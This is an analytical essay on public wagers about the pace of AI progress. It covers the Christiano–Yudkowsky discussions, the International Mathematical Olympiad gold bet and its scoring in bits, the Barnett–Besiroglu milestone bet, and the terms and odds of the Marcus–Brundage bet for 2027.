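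Christiano wanted to choose a single number, with one of them betting above it and the other below. A sudden jump in value would surprise him, but he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if a product failed to make money. Yudkowsky wondered whether he could win if income rose in jumps, but neither of them knew how to score jumpiness. Income was also a doubtful measure, because competing sellers may earn little from a product that is worth a great deal to its users. The idea went no further because Yudkowsky had no forecast to set against Christiano's.

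Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed a bet on a basket of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Yudkowsky would bet that more than a certain number of them would rise above their trends within two or three years. He preferred this to betting on a single test, because in 2015 he could not have predicted that AI would jump at Go in particular. He described what he wanted as options on a portfolio of trends, and argued that Christiano, who thought the world was orderly, should sell insurance against disorder cheaply. Cotra saw no reason why he should, because Christiano trusted market prices more than Yudkowsky did and would charge roughly the going rate.

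Christiano said he would take any bet that came with a way of counting breaks in trends. Yudkowsky still held back because his theory predicted that measured trends would continue even where the ability behind them did not keep up, since researchers work to raise the scores that people watch. He expected the jumps he cared about to come in things nobody had been measuring. Christiano predicted that Yudkowsky would call some new application a leap from nowhere, and that he himself would reply that nobody had measured it earlier because it had not been worth anything.

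Yudkowsky volunteered one forecast, that the time between AI first managing a task and AI surpassing the best people at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano immediately agreed to bet on this subject and asked for a number, such as how long AI would take to get from a median high-school student's level in mathematics to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (on which the two later published their only numerical disagreement). Yudkowsky worried that somebody would look up the past intervals and that he and Christiano would then both extend the same shrinking trend.

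Another idea was for Christiano to bet against superforecasters, people with measured records of accuracy. He expected to beat them on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky liked this because wherever Christiano's forecasts differed from ordinary ones, they would show what his theory added. But the two could bet against each other only if they disagreed with the superforecasters in different ways, and neither had a list of superforecasters' views on AI. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, pointed them to a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky decided that learning to outdo superforecasters in particular fields was a poor use of his effort. He had also gone along with them before, when they gave AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo won.

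### Spending, salaries and the Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky then tried working backwards from the two imagined futures, looking for events that would fit one better than the other. He offered two that would favour Christiano's view. The first was very high spending on a single model. If developers began to spend more than $50 billion, an observer should lean slightly towards Christiano's view, and at $10 trillion the observer should lean heavily towards it. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano's view made spending $10 trillion perhaps 20 times more likely than his own did. The second was ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year.

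Christiano and Yudkowsky hid some of their figures behind spoiler tags so that neither would be swayed by the other's guess. Christiano put the cost of the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, at around $10 trillion, though he gave that figure after reading Yudkowsky's. They had found a real disagreement, but it did not give them a bet, because Christiano had not predicted that such spending would happen by any particular date. If it never came, he could say it was still on the way, so only he could win a bet on it.

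Yudkowsky asked for something that could favour him and suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He thought an AI might prove it while the economy carried on as usual. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7 per cent a year, and supposed that Yudkowsky might put the chance above 90 per cent. With those two numbers, a proof coming first would favour Yudkowsky by 2.7 to 1, and growth coming first would favour Christiano by 6.7 to 1.

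Yudkowsky replied that his confidence was mostly about the growth. He put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if AGI was a long way off, and 40 per cent if it was within about five years, because people in a hurry might never get round to that problem. He thought 7 per cent was a low threshold that growth might reach for reasons other than AI, and he saw no good way to judge whether AI was driving the growth. Before betting at even 80 per cent, he wanted Shulman or a superforecaster to estimate when growth might reach 7 per cent without much help from AI.

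Yudkowsky's doubts about the proof need not have prevented a bet, provided that the bet was void if neither event happened. Suppose he gave 65 per cent to the proof coming first, 5 per cent (an invented figure) to growth coming first, and 30 per cent to the world ending with neither. By these estimates, he would have a 93 per cent chance (65 out of 70) of winning if the bet paid out. That result depends on the 5 per cent, a number he did not trust himself to supply. Christiano reduced what was at stake by adding that a proof would not surprise him much. Growth of 7 per cent would come fairly late in his scenario, which left plenty of time for a proof to come first.

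### Innovations worth four times the compute

The most technical proposal concerned compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Christiano said he would be surprised if a single clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and that each year a smaller jump would surprise him. Yudkowsky thought he would almost certainly win such a bet. He asked about the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies modern language models.

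Christiano checked the original paper on transformers and found that transformers had matched earlier translation systems with roughly a hundredth of the compute for English to German and a tenth for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view. But his claim was about the future, when he expected fields to be more crowded and small teams to find fewer large gains. He said it would be significant evidence against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain at translation the following year with a tenth of the compute.

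Yudkowsky tested the idea with an imaginary news story from 2023, in which DeepMind releases a superb translator and publishes a graph showing a twelvefold saving. The story showed that he and Christiano had not agreed which fields were crowded enough to count, or how to treat an innovation that needed six months of engineering before it worked. A team might also use its new idea to reach results that the old method could not match at all, leaving no saving to calculate. Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would publish the figures for their most expensive models. Both men thought they had found a real disagreement, but they stopped because they could not see how to measure the outcome.

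In November Yudkowsky raised a current example, a system called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. He wrote that if the claim was true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. The independent researcher Gwern then estimated that the best version of the previous system, MuZero, would have needed about four times as much play. Christiano answered that gains of two to four times a year were normal on that test. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress, and he later told Christiano "you win a Bayes point". Christiano accepted it as a small one, since the true size of the gain was still uncertain.

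Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed several other subjects without finding a bet. Christiano readily gave odds when asked, such as one in three that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024, but Yudkowsky had no odds of his own to offer. Christiano predicted that Nvidia's shares would lag those of other companies exposed to AI as competitors reduced its profit margin, and Yudkowsky had no opposing view. When Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that could not happen before output doubled in four years, Christiano named automated factories that build more factories, but Yudkowsky did not expect those before the end of the world either.

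### Two theories and one way of forecasting

Most of these attempts failed because both men would forecast the near term in the same way. Each thought the world of 2021 fit his own theory. Asked where some quantity would stand in three years, each would find the latest data and extrapolate the trend, as a competent superforecaster would. They would then arrive at the same probability, which left them no disagreement to bet on.

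Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an imaginary exchange in which he pointed to a trend, Christiano offered to bet that it would continue, and he protested, "No that is MY trend". He believed that if someone who had never seen the data had applied Christiano's theory, it would have made worse predictions than his own would have. Christiano believed the reverse. To test this, they would have needed to forecast without looking at the graphs. Yudkowsky suggested giving each bettor only the values for 2010 and 2011, but conceded that the bettors would also need to know very little about the field, and he and Christiano both knew too much.

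Christiano thought the difficulty was smaller than Yudkowsky claimed. He was happy to bet on quantities five or ten years away, where extrapolating a trend leaves more room for judgement, and he expected that they would disagree on almost any number they wrote down. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think he knew numbers. Christiano conceded that such bets might reward knowing more of the figures rather than having the better method.

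Christiano and Yudkowsky resorted to describing what they expected over the next few years, so that someone could later compare their predictions with what happened. They did not have to agree on odds for this, but it let each conclude afterwards that he had been right.

### Predicting the end without the path

Christiano was impatient because Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reasoned like Christiano were "caught flat-footed" by AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. Christiano thought a person could say that only if their own method had predicted better. He argued that anyone who calls a way of reasoning bad on the evidence "ought to be willing to bet about something", and he let Yudkowsky name any quantity or yes-or-no question, preferably about AI. He would also accept that they agreed about everything observable before AGI, but then neither could claim the better record. One reader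 of the published transcripts restated this as a choice for Yudkowsky, who could either stop citing AlphaGo in his favour or offer bets on similar future events.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the period before the end. His confident claims were about what happens once AI is far more capable than people. He compared AI progress to a craft climbing out of the atmosphere, whose ride is rough and unpredictable until it gets above the turbulence. His general point is sound, since anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

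Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky knew as little about the path as he claimed. She reminded him of his bet with Caplan and said that someone with such strong views on timing should expect something unusual before 2030. She took his views to imply a more than two-thirds chance of doom by then. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, later corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had never made such a forecast. Her argument still partly holds without that number, because anyone who thinks powerful AI may arrive soon has to give less probability to the futures in which it develops slowly, and some of those futures look different within a few years.

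People trust the forecast that a chess grandmaster will beat a weak player because they have seen thousands of such games. Nobody has seen an AGI arrive, so Yudkowsky's confidence in the endpoint rested on his analogies with human evolution and nuclear physics, and Christiano disputed what those showed. A lack of near-term predictions does not refute Yudkowsky's view, but it means he cannot count AlphaGo in its favor without also counting the years when nothing similar happened against it.

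Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 30 per cent chance each year to a startling jump in some important field, and Christiano gives 10 per cent (both figures are invented). A jump favours Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. A quiet year favours Christiano by only 1.3 to 1, but five quiet years favour him by 3.5 to 1. Christiano made a similar point about EfficientZero, saying he should gain a little credit every time something turned out to be boring. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky's view can be tested, but only slowly, and only if he writes down how much more often than Christiano he expects surprises, which he did not do in 2021.

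Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Christiano. He said that whenever he proposed an event that should embarrass Christiano, he was told that the present was still too unlike the conditions the theory described. Christiano admitted that his view depended on heavy investment and that AI in 2021 did not yet have enough. But he said a big commercial application would seriously trouble him if it came from a clever idea in a field where few people worked. He would be open to more such tests as the industry grew.

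### The candidate conditions in October 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). The two years together come to about a ninth of Christiano's $10 trillion. The money pays for data centres that serve customers and train many models, so it does not show that any one model has absorbed $50 billion. Ordinary programmers are also not earning $20 million a year. Even so, spending has moved in the direction that Yudkowsky said in advance would count for Christiano.

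Christiano's forecasts about particular products look worse. His curve for Codex allowed at most $320 million a year after five doublings. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above $65 billion at the end of July. If coding brought in just 1% of that, it would be twice his ceiling. Yudkowsky's offer of "anything else" would have won, although revenue on this scale before AGI fits Christiano's wider theory better than Yudkowsky's. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) gives little sign that competitors have weakened Nvidia's position.

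Christiano had also said that AI that looked very capable but added little value would count in Yudkowsky's favour. There is some evidence of this in software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

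Progress on some benchmarks has sped up. METR tests AI systems on tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Yudkowsky might therefore have won a basket bet on trends over time. But Cotra preferred a version that compared performance with model size, which would not have counted progress that came from building bigger models. The bet on fourfold innovations would still be hard to judge because, as Yudkowsky expected, the leading companies seldom publish the compute behind their models.

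Christiano predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually and visibly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If they are roughly right, the automation did become visible early, as Christiano predicted, but such a steep rise within six months is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

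No AI has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, and world output has not grown by 7 per cent a year for any sustained period since the two men talked. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. That result is much weaker than the hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line, and OpenAI warns that the results it has not checked formally may contain errors. If a machine proof arrived while growth was still ordinary, it could favour Yudkowsky by 3 to 1 at most, because Christiano had already given that outcome one chance in three.

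## Capability bets that have been settled

Christiano and Yudkowsky came out of their talks with one numerical disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, and each proof earns up to seven points. Roughly the top 8 per cent win gold. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that gold had required five complete solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four in the other three.

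### The Olympiad prediction

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put his own probability at under 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's at over 16 per cent. Both thought a gold unlikely, and the stake was their credibility. Christiano had competed in the IMO in 2008, and in 2021 he first thought that an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach. He became less sure within the week, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

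Christiano was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He put the chance that it would at under 4 per cent. His rule for picking the hardest problem in advance was to use problem 6, the last of the second day, by default. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. He expected machines to handle geometry and some kinds of algebra by long mechanical calculation, whereas hard combinatorics problems tend to need a new idea.

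Readers soon noticed that under the rule, the chosen problem could be an inequality in three variables that was easy for a computer. Christiano guessed that there might be a 10 per cent chance of this over four contests, and a 50 per cent chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give a 5 per cent chance of a solution by this route alone, which is more than his whole forecast. He kept his forecast and said readers could count it against him if he lost that way.

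The rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems, including problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. But by Christiano's rule the hardest problem was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. The system also took several days, far longer than the contest allows.

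In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and required them to agree. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) infers from the published scores that no language model found even the right final answer to it. Yudkowsky had therefore won on the question of gold. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct, but it could not be scored against Yudkowsky, who had never given a figure for it.

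### How they settled it

Traders had argued for months about the bet's terms on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money Manifold market that would pay out if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged an AI gold. Some thought a new model should count if it reached gold standard on the 2024 problems without having seen them, since Yudkowsky had originally spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Others pointed to Christiano's condition that the AI be built before the contest, which guards against models that have read the answers. Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

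Christiano later posted detailed rules on the market's page. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could draft many proofs but had to submit one for each problem, with no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. He admitted that Yudkowsky's wording allowed a looser reading, in which AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He would have given that version a probability of about 10 per cent, and said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it, they had been predicting different events.

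The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a contestant's score can change enormously if a team works in parallel and its leader submits only the best attempt, and he declined to comment on results whose methods companies had not disclosed beforehand. His warning is a good reason not to equate the models with human gold medallists, but it matters less to the prediction, because Christiano had explicitly allowed an AI to work in parallel and choose which proof to submit.

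The market had been above 80 per cent at one point but was at 45 per cent shortly before the contest. It jumped to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement and resolved in Yudkowsky's favour once Christiano confirmed the result.

### What the gold was worth

The score is the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 per cent and his own as 8 per cent:

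- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who trusted both equally at the start should therefore favour Yudkowsky at 67 per cent after the gold. If there had been no gold, they would have favoured Christiano at only 52 per cent.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could expect to gain much evidence from this prediction. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky had a 16 per cent chance of gaining one bit and an 84 per cent chance of losing 0.13, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. Christiano's average gain by his own probabilities was 0.04 bits. Either would have needed around twenty independent predictions like this one to expect to gain a full bit.

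Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if AI won gold, and invited him to publish a higher probability first, so that Christiano would gain more if it didn't. Yudkowsky kept to 16 per cent. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky won the exchange, although he too had thought that result unlikely. A reader who posted 30 per cent under Christiano's announcement, calling it "just an intuition", beat Christiano by 1.9 bits and Yudkowsky by 0.9.

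One commenter thought even a single bit was far too much. He proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's credibility by about 1.05 after a gold, which would move an undecided bystander from 50 per cent to just over 51, because neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied the question with much care. Christiano replied that doubling was the correct arithmetic for two forecasters in a weighted average, but he agreed that it was unreasonable as advice to readers and moved it into a footnote. He said that people already had other evidence about the two men, and that the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, while the important question was whose model of AI was right. Christiano was right to concede, since the formula measures the accuracy of two forecasts, and neither forecast followed from a theory of AI progress.

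### Whether the gold bears on takeoff speed

Before the outcome, Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. On takeoff, he reasoned that a gold would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort and social obstacles than on slow, smooth growth in the scale of machine learning. He planned a somewhat smaller update if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

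The same post contains the best argument for ignoring the result. Christiano described the prediction as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His theory of gradual takeoff concerns valuable industries with many competitors. Automated theorem proving in 2022 had little investment, little economic importance and almost no trend to extrapolate from, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about the theory.

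By 2025 the setting had become more like the world Christiano's theory describes. The golds came from general language models built by two of the richest AI developers, which announced identical scores within days of each other. In one year, AI had gone from solving four problems in several days to solving five in nine hours. Rivals arriving together after a strong result the year before fits Christiano's view of progress better than Yudkowsky's, even though the date favoured Yudkowsky. The golds are some evidence that AI mathematics moved faster than Christiano expected, but almost no evidence that its progress was abrupt.

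The medal also depended on which problems the organisers set. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where the hardest score 50. He rated the five that the models solved in 2025 between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, so Epoch AI concluded that the golds showed better reliability but no clearly new ability. Christiano had foreseen in 2022 that AI would have several attempts and that one of the papers might happen to suit machines.

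He had also been wrong about the kind of AI to expect. His main worry was that a traditional theorem prover would get gold in a lucky year, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to do hard combinatorics. Language models won gold, but they did not solve the hard combinatorics problem. Shortly before the contest, he judged that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected four years earlier, so it surprised him, but he had not ruled it out.

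### The bet with Michael Vassar

The 2025 results also met the terms of a cash bet. azsantosk (2023), in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, announced a bet with Michael Vassar, arranged on Twitter. The bet used the conditions of a Metaculus question but did not require the AI to be open-source. The question counted only the most recent Olympiad, to exclude models trained on the answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute.

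One reader thought this was too lenient and wanted to exclude any AI trained on earlier contest problems. Others replied that human contestants practise on the same problems and still find new ones hard. The exclusion would have made the bet nearly impossible to win, since developers train language models on much of the public internet.

Vassar had asked how winning such a bet could make people change their minds. azsantosk answered that they should be made to commit beforehand. He believed that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental, and he wanted those who disagreed to record their view while they still risked embarrassment if wrong. Several readers disagreed, arguing that a skill that takes broad intelligence in people may turn out to be separable in machines, as chess and Go were, and that research mathematics involves much longer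 problems that may have no solution. They found the gold neither very surprising nor very informative.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

An Olympiad gold was also one of seven milestones in a bet that Barnett and Besiroglu lost. Both had conceded by the end of 2023, about a year and a half before any AI won gold. They had offered the bet in response to an April 2022 forum post, which claimed a better than 30 per cent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to stake up to $1,000 that no more than one of the seven milestones would be met by a deadline. The table lists the milestones and Barnett's verdict on each, from a later comment.

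| Milestone | Barnett's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| One training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or using $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Existing growth in compute would reach it within about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
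| Over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's tests |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have overstated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

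Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett's $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. For the bets to be worthwhile, Tomás B. needed to think there was at least a 50 per cent chance that two or more milestones would be met by his deadline, and Helm-Burger at least a 75 per cent chance by his. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the second bet, but he took it because a chance of winning above 25 per cent was enough to make it worthwhile.

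Critics objected that the offer's odds did not contradict the post it was meant to answer, since someone who gives 30 per cent to imminent danger has no obvious reason to bet at odds that imply 75 per cent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 per cent chance should find two of them far more likely than that. His opponents thought this held for the benchmarks but not for the robot and the car. The original poster, who had since withdrawn the post, imagined an AI that was superb at writing software but had little grasp of the physical world. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were close while machines still could not wash dishes.

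Another reader complained that the bet was a poor deal for pessimists, who would risk $1,500 over nearly eight years to win $500, a return of under 4 per cent a year, and might not live to spend it. Helm-Burger was unconcerned. He was betting on frightening progress by 2030, which people could survive, and he mainly wanted to show that he meant what he said.

The bet began to look bad for Barnett within three months, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50 per cent on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9 per cent, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model. He cut his chance of winning to 50 per cent for 2026 and 25 per cent for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities of the two bets, so he no longer expected to profit from either. An opponent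 offered to bet again on something harder than MATH, but Barnett declined, saying that his original mistake had been carelessness.

By March 2023, people were claiming with every announcement that Barnett had won or lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, but the bet required over 80 per cent in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that the model had achieved this. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer, a reader suggested that it met the billion-dollar condition. Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run. He also said he was considering paying early because he didn't look forward to years of such arguments.

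Matthew Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, though he said he did not think he had lost yet. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both men paid, and one of the winners accepted the money on the understanding that he could return it if progress unexpectedly stalled. Traders on Manifold agreed that the concessions were sensible. The market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* stood at 8 per cent for the 2026 deadline, and its companion market for 2030 stood at 1.9 per cent at a different time.

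An early concession records the loser's forecast of the result, not the result itself. The bet also taught less than a reader might think about the claim that provoked it. One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept that dangerous AI was likely between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett refused. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, war and other delays to separate the two. Progress on tests had clearly surprised him, but he had never believed that the tests were close to AGI, and losing the bet gave him no reason to change that view.

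### Exams and pictures

Barnett was on the winning side of another dispute about exams. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his economics midterms, graded the result a D, and bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on a new midterm that March. One A could not settle a bet about six exams, but it came almost six years before the deadline. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. (His later wager with Barnett is about economic growth.)

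In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 AI would correctly draw complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth perched on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of five descriptions, one picture in ten got every detail right. That September he declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen model. Readers objected that some details were wrong and that he had replaced the people with robots, which he had done because Imagen's operators did not allow human figures. He withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms. Vitor's side had expected larger models to keep confusing which object went where, and this proved wrong within the three years.

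### Why the tally favours fast progress

The person who expected more from AI won all of these bets. The pattern is real, but several features of the bets make it look stronger than it is.

When people bet on whether AI will do something by a deadline, only the believer can win early, because the doubter has to wait for the deadline to pass. Suppose that people made twenty such bets in 2022 with a deadline of 2030, and that AI was going to succeed in half of them, spread evenly over the eight years. By 2026 the believers would have won five and lost none, even though they would eventually win only half of the twenty. The deadlines for Caplan's exam bet and Helm-Burger's wager are still in the future, so the doubters would not yet have won either bet even if AI had stalled in 2023.

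The results also overlap, so a count of five or six victories mostly reflects one surprise. The same Olympiad gold decided Yudkowsky's prediction and the Vassar bet, and met one of the seven milestones in Barnett's offer. Nearly all the other tests depended on the rapid improvement of large neural networks between 2022 and 2025.

Bettors also choose which forecasts to bet on. Christiano said that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with from a long conversation, and that it happened to be one where Christiano had overestimated the difficulty of something he knew well. Barnett and Besiroglu instead wrote their own list of milestones and let strangers decide whether to accept the bet, which was a mistake because the people most likely to accept knew the benchmarks better than they did. Five of the seven milestones could be met by software or spending alone, and they would lose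 if two were met. If they had bet only on the dishwashing robot, which Barnett kept defending after he gave up on the rest, they would not have had to pay in 2023.

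## The Marcus–Brundage bet on AI at the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced their bet on 30 December 2024, about two months after Brundage left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. This threshold is much higher than the one in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, which they stood to lose if AI met two of seven milestones. If Brundage wins, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

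Marcus and Brundage said a panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement would decide the bet, but their announcement named no judges. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so the verdict could come well into 2028. For each task, they must decide whether AI could do it at a modest cost, which the two men put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI does not need to have done the task by the deadline. The bettors did not want a task to count as a failure merely because it had no commercial value and no company had tried it. This rule favours Brundage, but the judges may have to rule on abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

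The AI also has to be reasonably general. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, since people also need to see films before they can write a good one. The judges would decide cases in between, such as whether it is general enough if one company's model does the mathematics and another's writes the novels.

### The ten tasks

The tasks come from two lists that Marcus wrote while challenging Elon Musk to bet. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022) lists five things Marcus predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029, adapted from a list he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge for a larger sum in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus wrote the second list, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*,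 in April 2024 in response to Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. It contains eleven things that ordinary people do and three that only the most skilled people manage.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen or babysitting, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They sorted the remaining ten tasks by the kind of person who can do them.

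| Who can do it | Task | List |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Both |
| Ordinary adults | 2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2022 |
| Ordinary adults | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | 2024 |
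| Ordinary adults | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Experts | 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
| Experts | 6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | 2022 |
| The most proficient people | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | 2024 |
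| The most proficient people | 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 |
| The most proficient people | 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | 2024 |
| The most proficient people | 10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | 2022 |

The AI must do tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human involvement, a condition that was not in the 2024 list. The bet is also harder to win than the challenge Marcus offered Musk in 2022, which required only three of five tasks and had a deadline two years after this bet's.

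Marcus and Brundage later amended two of the tasks. They added that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times for length and quality. The third task is listed among things ordinary adults can do, but this requirement makes it much harder, because few adults could write an obituary that the newspaper would print.

The other amendment narrowed the mathematics task after Davis, who had devised it, discussed it with the mathematician Daniel Litt, who was worried about how it was set up. Published proofs rely on results from other papers, which rely on others, so converting a single proof could mean converting a whole branch of mathematics first. The amended task is limited to proofs that use only definitions and theorems already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that a person could trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages.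 Marcus and Brundage have not yet set the page limit.

The amendment also set the test at 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and required the system to convert all 20 correctly. A system that converts 95 per cent of such papers correctly would pass only 36 per cent of the time, and one that converts 99 per cent would pass 82 per cent. The judges have the final say here too, and might allow a single error.

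### The odds and the pledge

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent. To win, he needs AI to complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, even if it completes the other seven.

Suppose that each of the seven is 95 per cent likely, each of the three is 50 per cent likely, and all ten are independent. All seven succeed with a probability of 70 per cent, and at least one of the three succeeds with a probability of 87.5 per cent, so Brundage has a 61 per cent chance of winning that way. If exactly six of the seven succeed, he needs at least two of the three, which adds nearly 13 percentage points. If only five succeed, he needs all three, which adds half a point. His total chance of winning is about 74 per cent. At these odds, his expected loss is about $3,600.

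| The seven other tasks | Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks | Brundage's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% each | 50% each, independent | 74% |
| 95% each | 50% each, but all three succeed or fail together | 50% |
| 95% each | 73% each, independent | 91% |
| Certain | 55% each, independent | 91% |
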